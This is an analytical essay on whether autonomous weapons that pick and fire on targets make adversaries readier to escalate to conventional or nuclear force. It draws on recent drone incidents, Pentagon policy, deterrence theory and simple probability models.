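# Whether Delegating Targeting and Firing to Machines Makes Adversaries Readier to Use Conventional or Nuclear Weapons

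## What is delegated to machines, and what an escalation threshold is

Armed forces delegate a task to a machine when they authorize it to carry out the task without a further human decision. They have begun to delegate three combat tasks: flying, choosing a target and firing. If one side in a conflict does this, its opponent may become readier to use force, larger weapons or, at the extreme, nuclear weapons. It may instead become more cautious. The opponent's response probably depends on which task the machine has taken over and how much the opponent knows about it.

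According to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said at a public event in 2016 that he feared rivals might let weapons kill on their own while the United States would not. He thought authoritarian governments might like such weapons because they leave the power to act with a handful of leaders. He said the United States "will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," except for things that happen faster than a person can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He widened that exception in a later interview with the Center for Public Integrity, saying that no human could keep up with war at machine speed, "so you've got to delegate to machines."

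In 2016, Work was concerned about the asymmetry between the two sides. A harder question is how the side facing such weapons would use its own forces in a crisis.

### Three tasks in one air patrol

Suppose state A sends armed jets to patrol a disputed stretch of sea, and state B sends fighters to meet them. If A's jets carry pilots, B's commander can warn them by radio, and they might lose their nerve. Shooting down a jet would kill someone, and A would probably retaliate.

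If software flies the jets while an officer on the ground in A still picks the targets and releases the weapons, B can shoot down a jet without killing anyone. That makes shooting less risky for B and perhaps easier for A to ignore. B also learns less from a close pass, which used to suggest an aggressive or clumsy pilot but may now reflect only a software setting. But as long as the officer must release the weapons, B can still stop the jet from firing by jamming its radio link.

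If A delegates target selection, the software marks B's fighters and radars as targets and the officer only approves or rejects them. B must now guess how the software classifies B's aircraft, for example whether it treats a hard turn towards the patrol as an attack, and how carefully the officer checks. Automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output more than it deserves, could turn approval into a formality. But someone in A can still refuse, and B can try to influence that person.

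If A also delegates firing to the jet, its commanders set the conditions before take-off and the jet shoots when its sensor data match them. Jamming no longer prevents the shot. Nobody in A is deciding whether to fire when the jet shoots, so B cannot frighten anyone into holding fire. B can only avoid meeting the conditions, and it may not know what they are. If a missile hits one of B's fighters, B's government has to work out whether A's government intended it, and A's own commanders may not be sure for some hours.

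The tasks need not pass to machines in this order. A crewed ship may carry a gun that finds and shoots at incoming missiles by itself. B also cannot easily see which tasks A has delegated. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* points out that a drone that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that follows a target a person has picked. The two differ in their software and in who made the last decision, and investigators may learn of this only from wreckage. B therefore reacts to what it believes about A's machines, and that belief may be wrong.

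Official definitions classify a weapon by how it selects and attacks targets, regardless of whether it flies itself. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) quotes nearly the same wording from Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on the subject. Under that policy, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon falls between the two, acting by itself while a person watches and can step in. The International Committee of the Red Cross stresses that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Under any of these definitions, a jet that flies itself but waits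 for a person to release its missile is not an autonomous weapon.

How much is delegated to a machine depends as much on how it is used as on how it is built. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril, which could carry out a whole attack unaided. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that they wait for an operator's final decision. The Turkish Kargu-2 is the reverse case. Its maker says that a human operator conducts its strikes, but some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report on Libya that it had attacked retreating forces there without a data link to an operator, which the maker disputes.

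### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

Militaries have delegated flying to machines more openly than any other task. The US Air Force tests this mainly with the X-62A, a fighter modified so that software can fly it. In 2023 it flew the first dogfight between an AI-controlled aircraft and a human pilot. In April 2026, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026), AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to fly it through 27 intercepts of airborne targets on eight flights. Each intercept involved flying into a tactical position against the other aircraft, but the tests did not include shooting at it. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, has since reported AI-controlled flights of standard F-16s, with a pilot aboard who can take back control by flipping a switch.

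The next step is uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, which the Air Force is building under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. In June 2026 the service ordered two designs into production, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A. Hindustan Times reports a goal of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, at about $30 million each. In July a YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported a similar shot by the YFQ-42A at the start of December.

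The Air Force's announcement of the July test, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), reserves every weapon release for a human operator. In the same announcement, General Dale White described the jets as able to carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person orders the shot and the machine does the rest. They also suggest that a small change in the procedure or parameters would make this aircraft an autonomous weapon. An opponent could not verify from outside that the procedure was being followed.

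In the war in Ukraine, both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many remotely controlled drones fail before they arrive. Both now routinely use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, in which a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone through the final seconds even if the link is lost. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The ministry added that a human decides whether to use the technology, but that does not mean a human decides on each target. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, says Ukraine's Hornet drone can recognise and select a Russian truck or armoured vehicle with no connection to its pilot.

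The best-documented case of full delegation is a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Russian operators had programmed the small drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once near it, the drone selected the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks, which its software had been trained to recognise. It missed them and exploded against a wall.

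The evidence for this account is good but comes mostly from the Ukrainian side. Ukrainian investigators found that drones used against the city had no antennas and carried a small commercial computer made by Nvidia. The computer was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read the terrain images used for navigation and the types of target the drone had been trained to attack. Times reporters saw the debris of two such drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model of computer from their photographs. This confirms the hardware, but a drone with a human pilot could carry the same computer. The evidence that these drones had no pilot is therefore mainly the missing antennas and the software, and both findings come from Ukrainian sources. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, judged this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian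 drone with such a system. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, repeated the finding for the news site Semafor but relied on the Times. People still chose the petrol station, but they left the choice of object within it to the drone and gave up any chance to call off the attack.

An earlier case rests on thinner evidence. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer described a single test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters, it said, flew towards the front with instructions to destroy whatever they met, and two Russian soldiers died. Campaigners against such weapons, quoted by the Associated Press in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), said in November 2026 that armed drones that strike independently had appeared in a few cases but had not been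 widely deployed.

Delegated firing is older and less controversial in defence against incoming fire, because a missile may leave no time for a person to decide. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, permits autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve most of them twice, before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that protect bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attack, provided that they shoot at objects and not at people. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would protect American and allied troops if the revision sped up fielding or cut back testing.

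### Thresholds and the ways of crossing them

An escalation threshold is the point in a conflict at which a state would use force more destructively or more widely. Any conflict has several. In the patrol example, B has one threshold for opening fire, another for attacking A's air bases, and another for considering nuclear weapons. Delegation makes B readier to escalate if it lowers one of these thresholds, so that a smaller provocation is enough.

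Nobody can observe a threshold directly, so researchers infer thresholds from official statements, survey answers, players' moves in wargames and states' conduct in past incidents. These sources can conflict. Governments announce some thresholds, as Russia did in its 2024 nuclear doctrine, but a government may bluff, keep its wording vague, or find in a crisis that it does not want to do what it promised.

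States cross thresholds in three ways. Escalation is deliberate when a government intends it, as when B bombs A's air base because it expects to gain from it. Escalation is inadvertent when a government intends an act but misjudges its effect on the other side. A might let its jets attack B's air-defence radars as a limited measure, unaware that B relies on the same radars for warning of a nuclear attack. Escalation is accidental when it follows from an act that nobody intended, for example if the software mistakes a tanker aircraft for a bomber and fires.

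Delegation blurs the line between inadvertent and accidental escalation, because A's commanders did intend to switch the weapon on. A workable rule is to call the escalation inadvertent if the weapon did what they wanted but they misjudged how B would react, and accidental if it attacked something they would have spared. B sees only the explosion, so it may be unable to tell either kind from deliberate escalation.

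Strategic stability is a situation in which nuclear-armed rivals feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. It depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear forces or the systems that command them, and they can use conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. If B believed that swarms of A's drones could find and destroy its missile launchers, it might fear losing its second strike and feel pressed to use the missiles while it still had them. In the short run, B's belief matters more than the drones' actual ability.

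### Four possible responses

An opponent facing weapons that target and fire on their own might use force more often, for example by shooting at every uncrewed aircraft that comes near, where it used to hold back from shooting at crewed ones for fear of killing a pilot. It might use larger conventional weapons, for example to strike the airfield that launches the drones because shooting them down one at a time is hopeless. It might use nuclear weapons. Or it might delegate its own firing decisions to machines, so that its defences can react as fast as the weapons that threaten them.

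These responses need not rise or fall together. B could shoot down far more of A's drones yet become more cautious about attacking A's air bases, if the drones gave both governments a low-risk way to show resolve. So a finding about one response cannot be assumed to hold for the others, and evidence that states fire at drones freely is not evidence that they are closer to nuclear use. Delegation could also make B less ready to respond in each of these ways. For example, B might keep its aircraft away from weapons that it cannot warn off.

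The fourth response, delegating in turn, is easy to overlook because it involves no violence at first. Its effect comes in the next crisis, when two sets of machines meet and neither side has an officer who can pause. There is already some sign of this response in official thinking. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a passage that gives two reasons why US forces might have to adopt completely autonomous systems: the speed of future warfare and "our adversaries' own advances in AI". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own, so for now the passage is evidence only of a motive. Ukraine is a poor test of whether one side delegates because the other has. Both armies there have moved towards autonomy, but jamming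 and attacks on drone pilots gave each of them reason enough to do so, whatever the other had delegated.

### What neighbouring weapons can reveal

Few studies examine autonomous conventional weapons directly. Much of the evidence concerns two other kinds of system, each of which shares only one important feature with these weapons.

A remotely piloted aircraft has no crew aboard, but a person controls its flight and weapons from a distance. How states respond to losing one is a fair guide to how they would respond to losing an autonomous aircraft, since nobody on board dies in either case. Remotely piloted aircraft are a poor guide to how states would respond to an attack by an autonomous one, because a person chooses to take every shot a remotely piloted aircraft fires, and the victim can hold that person's government to account for the choice.

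An automated nuclear launch system is one that, once switched on, could launch nuclear weapons without a further human decision. The usual example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, built to secure retaliation even if the leadership was dead. Because such a system is meant to respond to a nuclear attack, an opponent can normally avoid triggering it by not launching one. An autonomous drone on patrol, by contrast, may fire in an ambiguous encounter on any day, and its mistakes may kill a few people rather than millions. An adversary might therefore probe such drones every week, even if it would never risk triggering an automated nuclear launch.

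## Deterrence theory: how delegated firing changes threats, timing and the cost of fighting

Deterrence theory assumes that B chooses whether to attack A's drones, probe them or avoid them by comparing the losses it expects from each option, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. Delegated firing changes several quantities in that comparison, and some of the changes encourage B to attack or probe while others discourage it. Nobody has measured these quantities, so theory can show which ones matter and in which direction, but not how large their effects would be.

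### Threats that a machine would carry out

A state (A) that wants to coerce a nuclear-armed rival (B) has trouble making its threats believable. If B can retaliate, a nuclear strike on B would ruin A as well, so B has good reason to think that A is bluffing. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) illustrates a way around this problem with a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker knows that the driver would never crash on purpose. But the driver might accept a small risk of crashing for a minute or so, which makes the threat believable.

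Schelling, an economist, called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It is the basis of brinkmanship, the practice of coercing an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Theorists often explain brinkmanship through the game of chicken, in which two cars race towards each other and the first driver to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

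In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) apply this reasoning to automated nuclear launch and test it in survey experiments in Britain. A computer will carry out a suicidal strike unless someone has programmed it not to, so a leader who switches on such a system gives up some of the ability to back down. Putting missiles on hair-trigger alert or giving launch authority to junior officers also raises the risk, but a person must still decide to fire.

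A state could use autonomous conventional weapons to make a smaller threat of the same kind. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines American robots on the border between the two Koreas, programmed to strike North Korea if enough of its troops cross. To convince South Korea that Washington would not call the robots off, the designers would have to make them cut contact with American commanders at the moment of attack.

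B's side of the choice fits in one line of algebra. Let p be the chance that A's machines strike if B resists, and q the chance that they strike by mistake even if B yields. Let L be B's loss from a strike and c the cost to B of yielding, for instance by giving up a claim to the disputed sea. Resisting costs B pL on average. Yielding costs c, plus qL for the risk that the strike comes anyway. If B knows these values and wants only to keep its expected loss down, it resists when

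(p − q)L < c.

Suppose B loses L = 100 if it is struck and c = 10 if it yields. If the machines would strike with probability 0.20 when B resists and never by mistake, yielding reduces B's expected loss from a strike by 20. That is more than the 10 B loses by yielding, so B yields. If the machines would also strike with probability 0.12 after B has yielded, yielding reduces that expected loss by only 8. B then resists, because the machines' errors have weakened the threat they were supposed to strengthen.

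This result depends on what kind of error the machine makes. The example keeps p at 0.20 while q rises, which means the machine misreads B's behaviour, sometimes holding fire when B resists and sometimes firing when B has backed off. If the mistakes instead come on top of a 0.20 chance of an intended strike, p rises to about 0.30, the gap between p and q is just under 0.18, and B still yields. So random malfunctions make the world more dangerous for everyone but weaken a threat only a little, far less than a failure to tell resistance from compliance does.

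Schelling treated accidental firing mainly as a drawback for the side that makes the threat. He compared it to a watchdog that bites passers-by as well as trespassers, and assumed that the risk of accident grows in proportion to the threat. His formula also shows which threats benefit A. Suppose, again for illustration, that a strike would harm A 49 times as much as B's yielding would benefit it. If the machine's chance of a mistaken strike is one-tenth of its chance of an intended one, A gains on average from any threat below 20%, and B gives way to any threat above about 11%, so a threat between those levels works. If the chance of a mistake is six-tenths as large, as in the example where B resists, A gains on average only from threats below about 3%, but B would resist any threat below 25%, so A has no threat worth making.

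B also has to believe that yielding will end the danger. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists this among the conditions for deterrence to work, holding that a defender must convince its opponent that it will not carry out the threat if the opponent complies. Cutting the radio link to an autonomous weapon makes a threat firmer, but it also makes that assurance harder to believe. Leys describes how this might happen. In his scenario, the United States orders autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet in the South China Sea, then loses the satellites it needs to reach them. Two weeks later the two countries agree a ceasefire, but one of the submersibles, still out of contact, sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot recall the rest, and China breaks off the talks. In the terms of the inequality, q has risen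 almost to p, so China gains almost nothing by stopping.

None of this affects B unless B believes that A has delegated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could support the claim by testing the system, announcing it publicly or telling its rival privately. They think that even a partly believed claim could help, since B might worry that A has taken the risk. But even an inspection would prove little. Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that a state could change the software back minutes after it. Schelling noted that evidence that a weapon works may also help the enemy defend against it. The most convincing evidence for an autonomous weapon would be the exact conditions under which it fires, which B would also need to know to evade or fool it.

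A therefore has reason to bluff, by claiming to have delegated while keeping an officer in charge, and B has reason to doubt A even when the claim is true. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) considers a naval blockade of uncrewed vessels set to attack any foreign ship that comes too close. If the vessels are reliable and the approaching fleet knows it, they act as a tripwire, which Sacks considers the most stable arrangement. If they are unreliable but the fleet believes they are reliable, the blockade is a bluff that lasts until someone tests it. If they are reliable but the fleet does not believe it, the fleet may sail into fire that it would otherwise have avoided. If they are unreliable and the fleet is unsure about them, neither side knows what will happen when the fleet approaches, which is brinkmanship. Secrecy about military software can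 easily lead to the third case, in which delegation adds violence without adding deterrence.

A more fundamental problem with committing through a machine is that a person still has to switch it on. If B doubts that a sane leader would order a ruinous strike, B can equally doubt that a sane leader would activate a system that might launch one. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that people must build the system, activate it and perhaps refrain from overriding it, and that leaders may be reluctant to do so. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also observes that leaders generally avoid limiting their own options over escalation.

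Schelling's driver suggests a reply, since he accepts a risk of something he would never accept as a certainty. That reply works for a short crisis but is weaker for weapons that patrol all year, because the risk accumulates. For example, an arbitrary 1% monthly risk of a mistaken strike comes to about 11% over twelve months. Both drivers may also throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Schelling listed this among the ways a threat can fail, because the target may already have committed itself without managing to say so in time.

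The size of L also limits what threats from autonomous conventional weapons can achieve. If B stands to lose only a fighter, worth 5 on the same scale, even the certainty of losing it cannot make B give up something worth 10. A's armed jets could still coerce B, but mainly because B would fear what a shoot-down might lead to. The commitment argument therefore applies most strongly to automated nuclear launch. For a drone patrol, it implies that B will avoid the drones when it gives up little by doing so, and will otherwise challenge them.

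### The pressure to fire first

A state may also attack because it fears that the other side is about to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Two governments that both want peace can still go to war, because each knows that the other is afraid and may therefore strike first.

The standard model makes three assumptions. The state prefers peace to any war, it would rather strike first than second if war is coming, and it must choose now between striking and waiting. Let F be its loss if it strikes first, and S its loss if the other side does. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes and S if one does. Striking costs F for certain. The state therefore strikes first when its belief that the other side will attack, expressed as a probability, is greater than

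F/S.

If, for illustration, a state would lose 60 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, it attacks only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 60% (60/100). If its rival then deploys autonomous weapons that could destroy much more before anyone responded, the loss from being struck first rises to 150 and the threshold falls to 40% (60/150). If the state acquires similar weapons and can disarm more of its rival with a first strike, its loss from striking first may fall to 45, which lowers the threshold to 30% (45/150). A government that put the chance of attack at 35% would wait when the threshold was 40% but strike when it was 30%. Its rival can make the same calculation, so each has a reason to think the other more likely to attack.

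Horowitz developed the argument about speed in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*, and returned to it in 2026. Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act faster than an opponent can respond. In a crisis, leaders may fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. That fear could lead them to adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as launching on warning of an attack before any missile has landed, or giving commanders authority to launch in advance. Horowitz adds that faster missiles create a similar pressure, but that AI combines speed with automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, argues that AI alone is unlikely to transform strategy, but that it reinforces the destabilising effects of existing advanced weapons and leaves less time to decide.

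Altmann and Sauer are more concerned about fighting that starts without a human decision. They imagine two swarms of autonomous weapons facing each other at close range during a crisis. Each side's software has to respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, because a slower swarm may be destroyed. A malfunction, an abrupt turn or sun glint mistaken for a rocket flame could then set off an exchange of fire. Neither side could test for this in advance, because neither has the other's software.

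Their evidence that algorithms run away like this comes from commerce. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon cost $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices, until automatic safeguards suspended trading. Rival armed forces have no comparable authority that can halt them both. These cases show that two automated systems, each working as designed, can produce a result that neither owner wanted. They are a weak guide to how often this would happen between weapons, which operate under different rules and whose owners have much more reason to build in restraint.

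The two mechanisms differ in who escalates. In the inequality, a government weighs its fears and attacks on purpose, whereas in the clash of swarms, programmers have made that judgement in advance and the first shot may surprise both governments. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes automated self-defence of this sort as a way a state could in effect delegate the start of a conflict to a machine. Leys adds that a learning system might adopt pre-emptive attack as a tactic without its commanders having foreseen it.

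Speed also takes away the time in which a frightened government might find out that it was wrong. If a warning raises its estimate of an attack to 50%, ten minutes of checking might bring the estimate down to 5%. A government with a threshold of 60% would wait for the check. A government with a threshold of 30% would already be past it and would need those ten minutes to avoid acting on a mistake, but faster weapons on the other side may not leave it that time.

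The case for alarm is much weaker once both sides have a secure second-strike capability. If B can retaliate with nuclear weapons whatever A does, A saves little by going first, so F moves towards S and the ratio towards 1. At 95/100 A would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking, and if F equals S no degree of fear justifies striking first. This is why confidence in second-strike forces is central to Horowitz's account. States that have this confidence should be slow to take risks with AI in their nuclear systems, while those that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted by automation. He also doubts that rapid defeat in a conventional war would necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence, since nuclear war plans already assume that things have gone badly, though he notes that the picture is more complicated where conventional and nuclear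 forces share command systems. Much of the argument about speed depends on the technical question of whether autonomous weapons could threaten the second-strike forces themselves.

Another weakness is the assumption that faster fighting forces governments to decide faster. A swarm may have half a second to react, but the government that sent it has longer. Losing twenty drones in an instant doesn't stop that government from deliberating, unless its whole defence depends on them or it has programmed other machines to respond. Cheap, replaceable drones might even reduce S, because a surprise attack on them destroys less of value than an attack on crewed aircraft. The pre-emption model is most persuasive where a first strike could decide a war, for instance by destroying most of an air force on the ground, and much less so for skirmishes between patrols.

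Automation may also slow decisions down. Horowitz suggests that software that detects missile launches sooner would give leaders more time to consider their response. Schwartz and Horowitz report a similar argument that automated nuclear launch would spare leaders from rushing to fire before they are killed, because a machine would be certain to retaliate. In the model, A's assured retaliation raises F for B, so B is less willing to strike first. But the same machine would raise the risk of retaliation against an attack that never happened. Schwartz and Horowitz find that nearly all scholars, including the relative optimists, see substantial danger in removing people from nuclear decisions.

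### Cheaper fighting

Timing matters only once a crisis is under way, but delegation may also change how often crises begin, because a government that sends machines does not risk its pilots' lives. Sacks expects this to lower the political barriers to military operations, especially in countries that place a high value on their soldiers' lives. Altmann and Sauer agree, but add that a weapon is not necessarily used more just because it is cheap. They think the temptation comes from the combination of low risk to the attacker's own people, low cost, and swarms that are hard to defend against.

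States may also find it easier not to retaliate when an incident causes no casualties. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) predicts that states with remotely piloted aircraft will start more military operations, because no pilot is at risk, but that the public and the armed forces will demand less revenge when an opponent shoots one down. The aircraft can also collect intelligence that corrects misjudgements and allows more limited strikes. Lin-Greenberg tested the theory with methods that included wargames for military officers, and concludes that the spread of such aircraft will make military confrontations more frequent but unlikely to escalate.

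Those two effects pull against each other, so the total depends on their relative size. Let N be the number of incidents in a year and e the chance that any one of them escalates. Delegation raises the expected number of escalations if

N(after) × e(after) > N(before) × e(before).

Suppose that crewed patrols lead to 10 incidents a year and that each has a 4% chance of escalating. The expected number of escalations is 0.4. If machines triple the incidents to 30 but reduce the chance to 1%, the expected number falls to 0.3. If they reduce the chance only to 2%, it rises to 0.6. Assuming that the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one escalation is 34% with crewed patrols, 26% with machines at the lower risk per incident, and 45% at the higher. Tripling the incidents therefore raises the overall risk unless the chance per incident falls below about 1.3%. Even if each drone incident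 is less likely to escalate than a clash between crewed aircraft, a researcher also needs to know how many more incidents drones cause before concluding that they make war less likely.

Autonomous weapons differ from remotely piloted ones in ways that affect both how likely crises are and how dangerous they become. Leys considers a scenario in which an American F-35 patrols the South China Sea with four autonomous escorts. A Chinese drone comes so close that one escort classifies it as a danger to the F-35 and rams the drone. No one dies, so both governments find it easier to hold back than if a pilot had been lost. Both also respond by sending more uncrewed patrols, and neither knows how its software will interact with the other's. Leys concludes that such weapons may make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous".

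A machine's mistake can also give governments a reason not to retaliate. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish military jet with several politicians aboard, and Moscow says that the targeting software may have malfunctioned. Washington, which does not want a war with Russia, can accept the explanation, true or not, and call for inspections where it might otherwise have had to strike. In Leys's words, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." That would lower e. But as Leys recognises, the injured state may still hold the weapon's owner responsible and may think it has to retaliate to protect its credibility. Governments that expect others to accept a malfunction as an explanation could also use it to disguise deliberate attacks, and after a few suspicious accidents their rivals may stop believing it.

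The comparison of incidents has a larger flaw, because it counts casualties on only one side. If a drone kills the crew of one of B's fighters, the theory gives no reason to expect B to be forgiving, so e falls only when the machine is the target. An autonomous jet would make incidents safer if it were only ever shot down, but if it shoots back, it adds a second kind of incident that is more likely to escalate. The arithmetic also treats every incident as separate, although a government that tolerates nine losses may not tolerate a tenth. Finally, it gives every escalation the same weight, although ten exchanges of fire over the sea are plainly better than one strike on a nuclear base.

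Replacing soldiers with machines may also weaken deterrence. States have long used soldiers as tripwires. Sacks cites the American brigade sent to West Berlin in 1961 to guarantee that a Soviet attack would bring the United States into the war. Such a force deters because its soldiers would die and their government could not ignore it, an effect robots cannot reproduce. Leys argues that if the United States replaced its troops in South Korea with autonomous sentries, South Korean leaders might trust its commitment less and build up their own forces, perhaps even nuclear ones. He sees less of a problem if the machines support soldiers who stay. By the same logic, an opponent that would never attack a line of troops might attack a line of robots to find out how much their owner cares, especially if the owner is known to tolerate losing machines.

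### Whether one side's delegation draws in the other

If one side delegates firing to machines and the other does not, the second side's people may be too slow to defend themselves. In 2016, Robert Work worried about rivals that delegate firing and admitted that the Pentagon had not worked out how to compete with them. Altmann and Sauer, who report his remark, expect an arms race because speed gives a decisive edge and human reaction time cannot improve.

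In the pre-emption model, matching A could make B less inclined to attack on purpose. In the earlier illustrative figures, A's fast weapons raised B's loss from being second from 100 to 150 and cut its threshold for striking first from 60% to 40%. If B lets machines fire its air defences, it might bring that loss back down to 100 and the threshold back up to 60%. But B's machines could also fire by mistake, which would increase the risk of accidental escalation. If each side's weapons had a 2% chance a month of firing by mistake, the chance of at least one such shot within a year would rise from about 22% with one side's machines to about 38% with both, without counting any shots caused by the machines reacting to each other.

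B's uncertainty about how much A has delegated adds to the pressure. B may prepare for the worse case, and A may then treat those preparations as proof of bad intent. Sacks connects this to the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on when one state's search for security threatens another. Jervis thought the situation was "doubly dangerous" when attacking was easier than defending and nobody could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Sacks argues that secrecy about autonomous weapons pushes the United States and China towards that situation. Offensive and defensive uses can be hard to tell apart because air-defence software that fires in a tenth of a second could protect an airfield or an invasion fleet.

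It is less clear how many states could join such a race. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomy to spread easily, because thieves can copy software and the civilian market already supplies the sensors. Leys replies that many can build a cheap drone that dives at anything that moves, but only the richest militaries will soon be able to build a weapon that can beat an advanced air force. The evidence so far fits both judgements fairly well. The Russian drones used against Zaporizhzhia carried a commercial computer, while the autonomous jets closest to service belong to the United States. Many armies are therefore likely to feel pressure to match their rivals' small autonomous drones, but only a few to match autonomous combat aircraft.

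Some governments may delegate firing to machines regardless of what their rivals do. Horowitz notes that authoritarian rulers often distrust their own soldiers, who might turn their weapons on the regime. Robotic forces controlled by a few loyalists would remove that danger. If this is the motive, one state's restraint would do little to influence its rival, and an apparent arms race might be two states acting for separate reasons.

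Armed forces also have reasons to limit delegation, most obviously that they want their weapons to work. Horowitz describes the difficulty of testing AI thoroughly as a main obstacle to its adoption by the American military. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that commanders are encouraged to keep a person involved by the fear that machines could kill friendly troops faster than anyone could intervene. These reasons are strongest for nuclear weapons and weakest for defence against missiles and massed drones.

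Even there, B has alternatives to delegation. It could also reduce what it stands to lose from a first blow by dispersing its aircraft, building shelters and keeping reserves out of range. These measures cost money and take years, while changing the software may take an afternoon, so a government that finds itself exposed in the middle of a crisis is more likely to choose delegation than one that has prepared in peacetime.

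## Technical and strategic analyses: how attacks by machines could lead to larger or nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed states protect their missiles by hiding them, moving them and keeping some far away. Submarines carry some, and trucks carry others along roads and through forests. If A's autonomous weapons could find and destroy B's missiles, B might fire them before it lost them. Analysts discuss this danger most, but B could also turn to larger or nuclear weapons because it was losing a conventional war too quickly, because it could not stop massed drones one at a time, or because it put armed swarms in the same class as chemical and nuclear weapons. Most of these analyses concern weapons that no army has yet used in these ways, so they can show what would have to be true for B to escalate, but not how likely that is.

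### Finding hidden nuclear forces

In June 2025 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, published an analysis by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of how AI in conventional forces could affect nuclear risk. They expect autonomy to improve weapons and sensors that already have some potential to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces, such as precision missiles and the surveillance systems that find their targets. As these improve, the adversary comes under more pressure to launch first in a crisis. The state that has them may also become bolder, and attack the adversary's nuclear forces with conventional weapons because it expects to succeed.

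A disarming attack has to be almost perfect. The security analyst Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, said that it would require pinpointing all of a rival's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. If B has n launchers and A destroys each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is

pⁿ.

At p = 0.95, A has about a 36% chance of destroying all of 20 launchers but only a 0.6% chance of destroying all of 100. On average, five of the 100 would survive, and each might carry a warhead that could destroy a city. In a real attack, the launchers' chances of survival would not be independent, because a single flaw in A's software could save many of them and A could expose them all by breaking a single code.

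At sea, A would need to follow every missile submarine on patrol. Horowitz describes how sensors placed in advance in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could report submarines as they pass, and how software could help plan the search and keep track of what it found. The US Office of Naval Research set up Task Force Ocean, a project that sought to train algorithms to track better than people do.

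Horowitz doubts that any of this would make the oceans transparent. An underwater drone has to be quiet and stay out for a long time, yet it has little room for batteries and cannot easily send a message through water. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors. Better software solves only some of these problems. An autonomous weapon could attack without reporting first, but a disarming attack has to reach every submarine at about the same time, which is hard to coordinate among weapons that cannot communicate.

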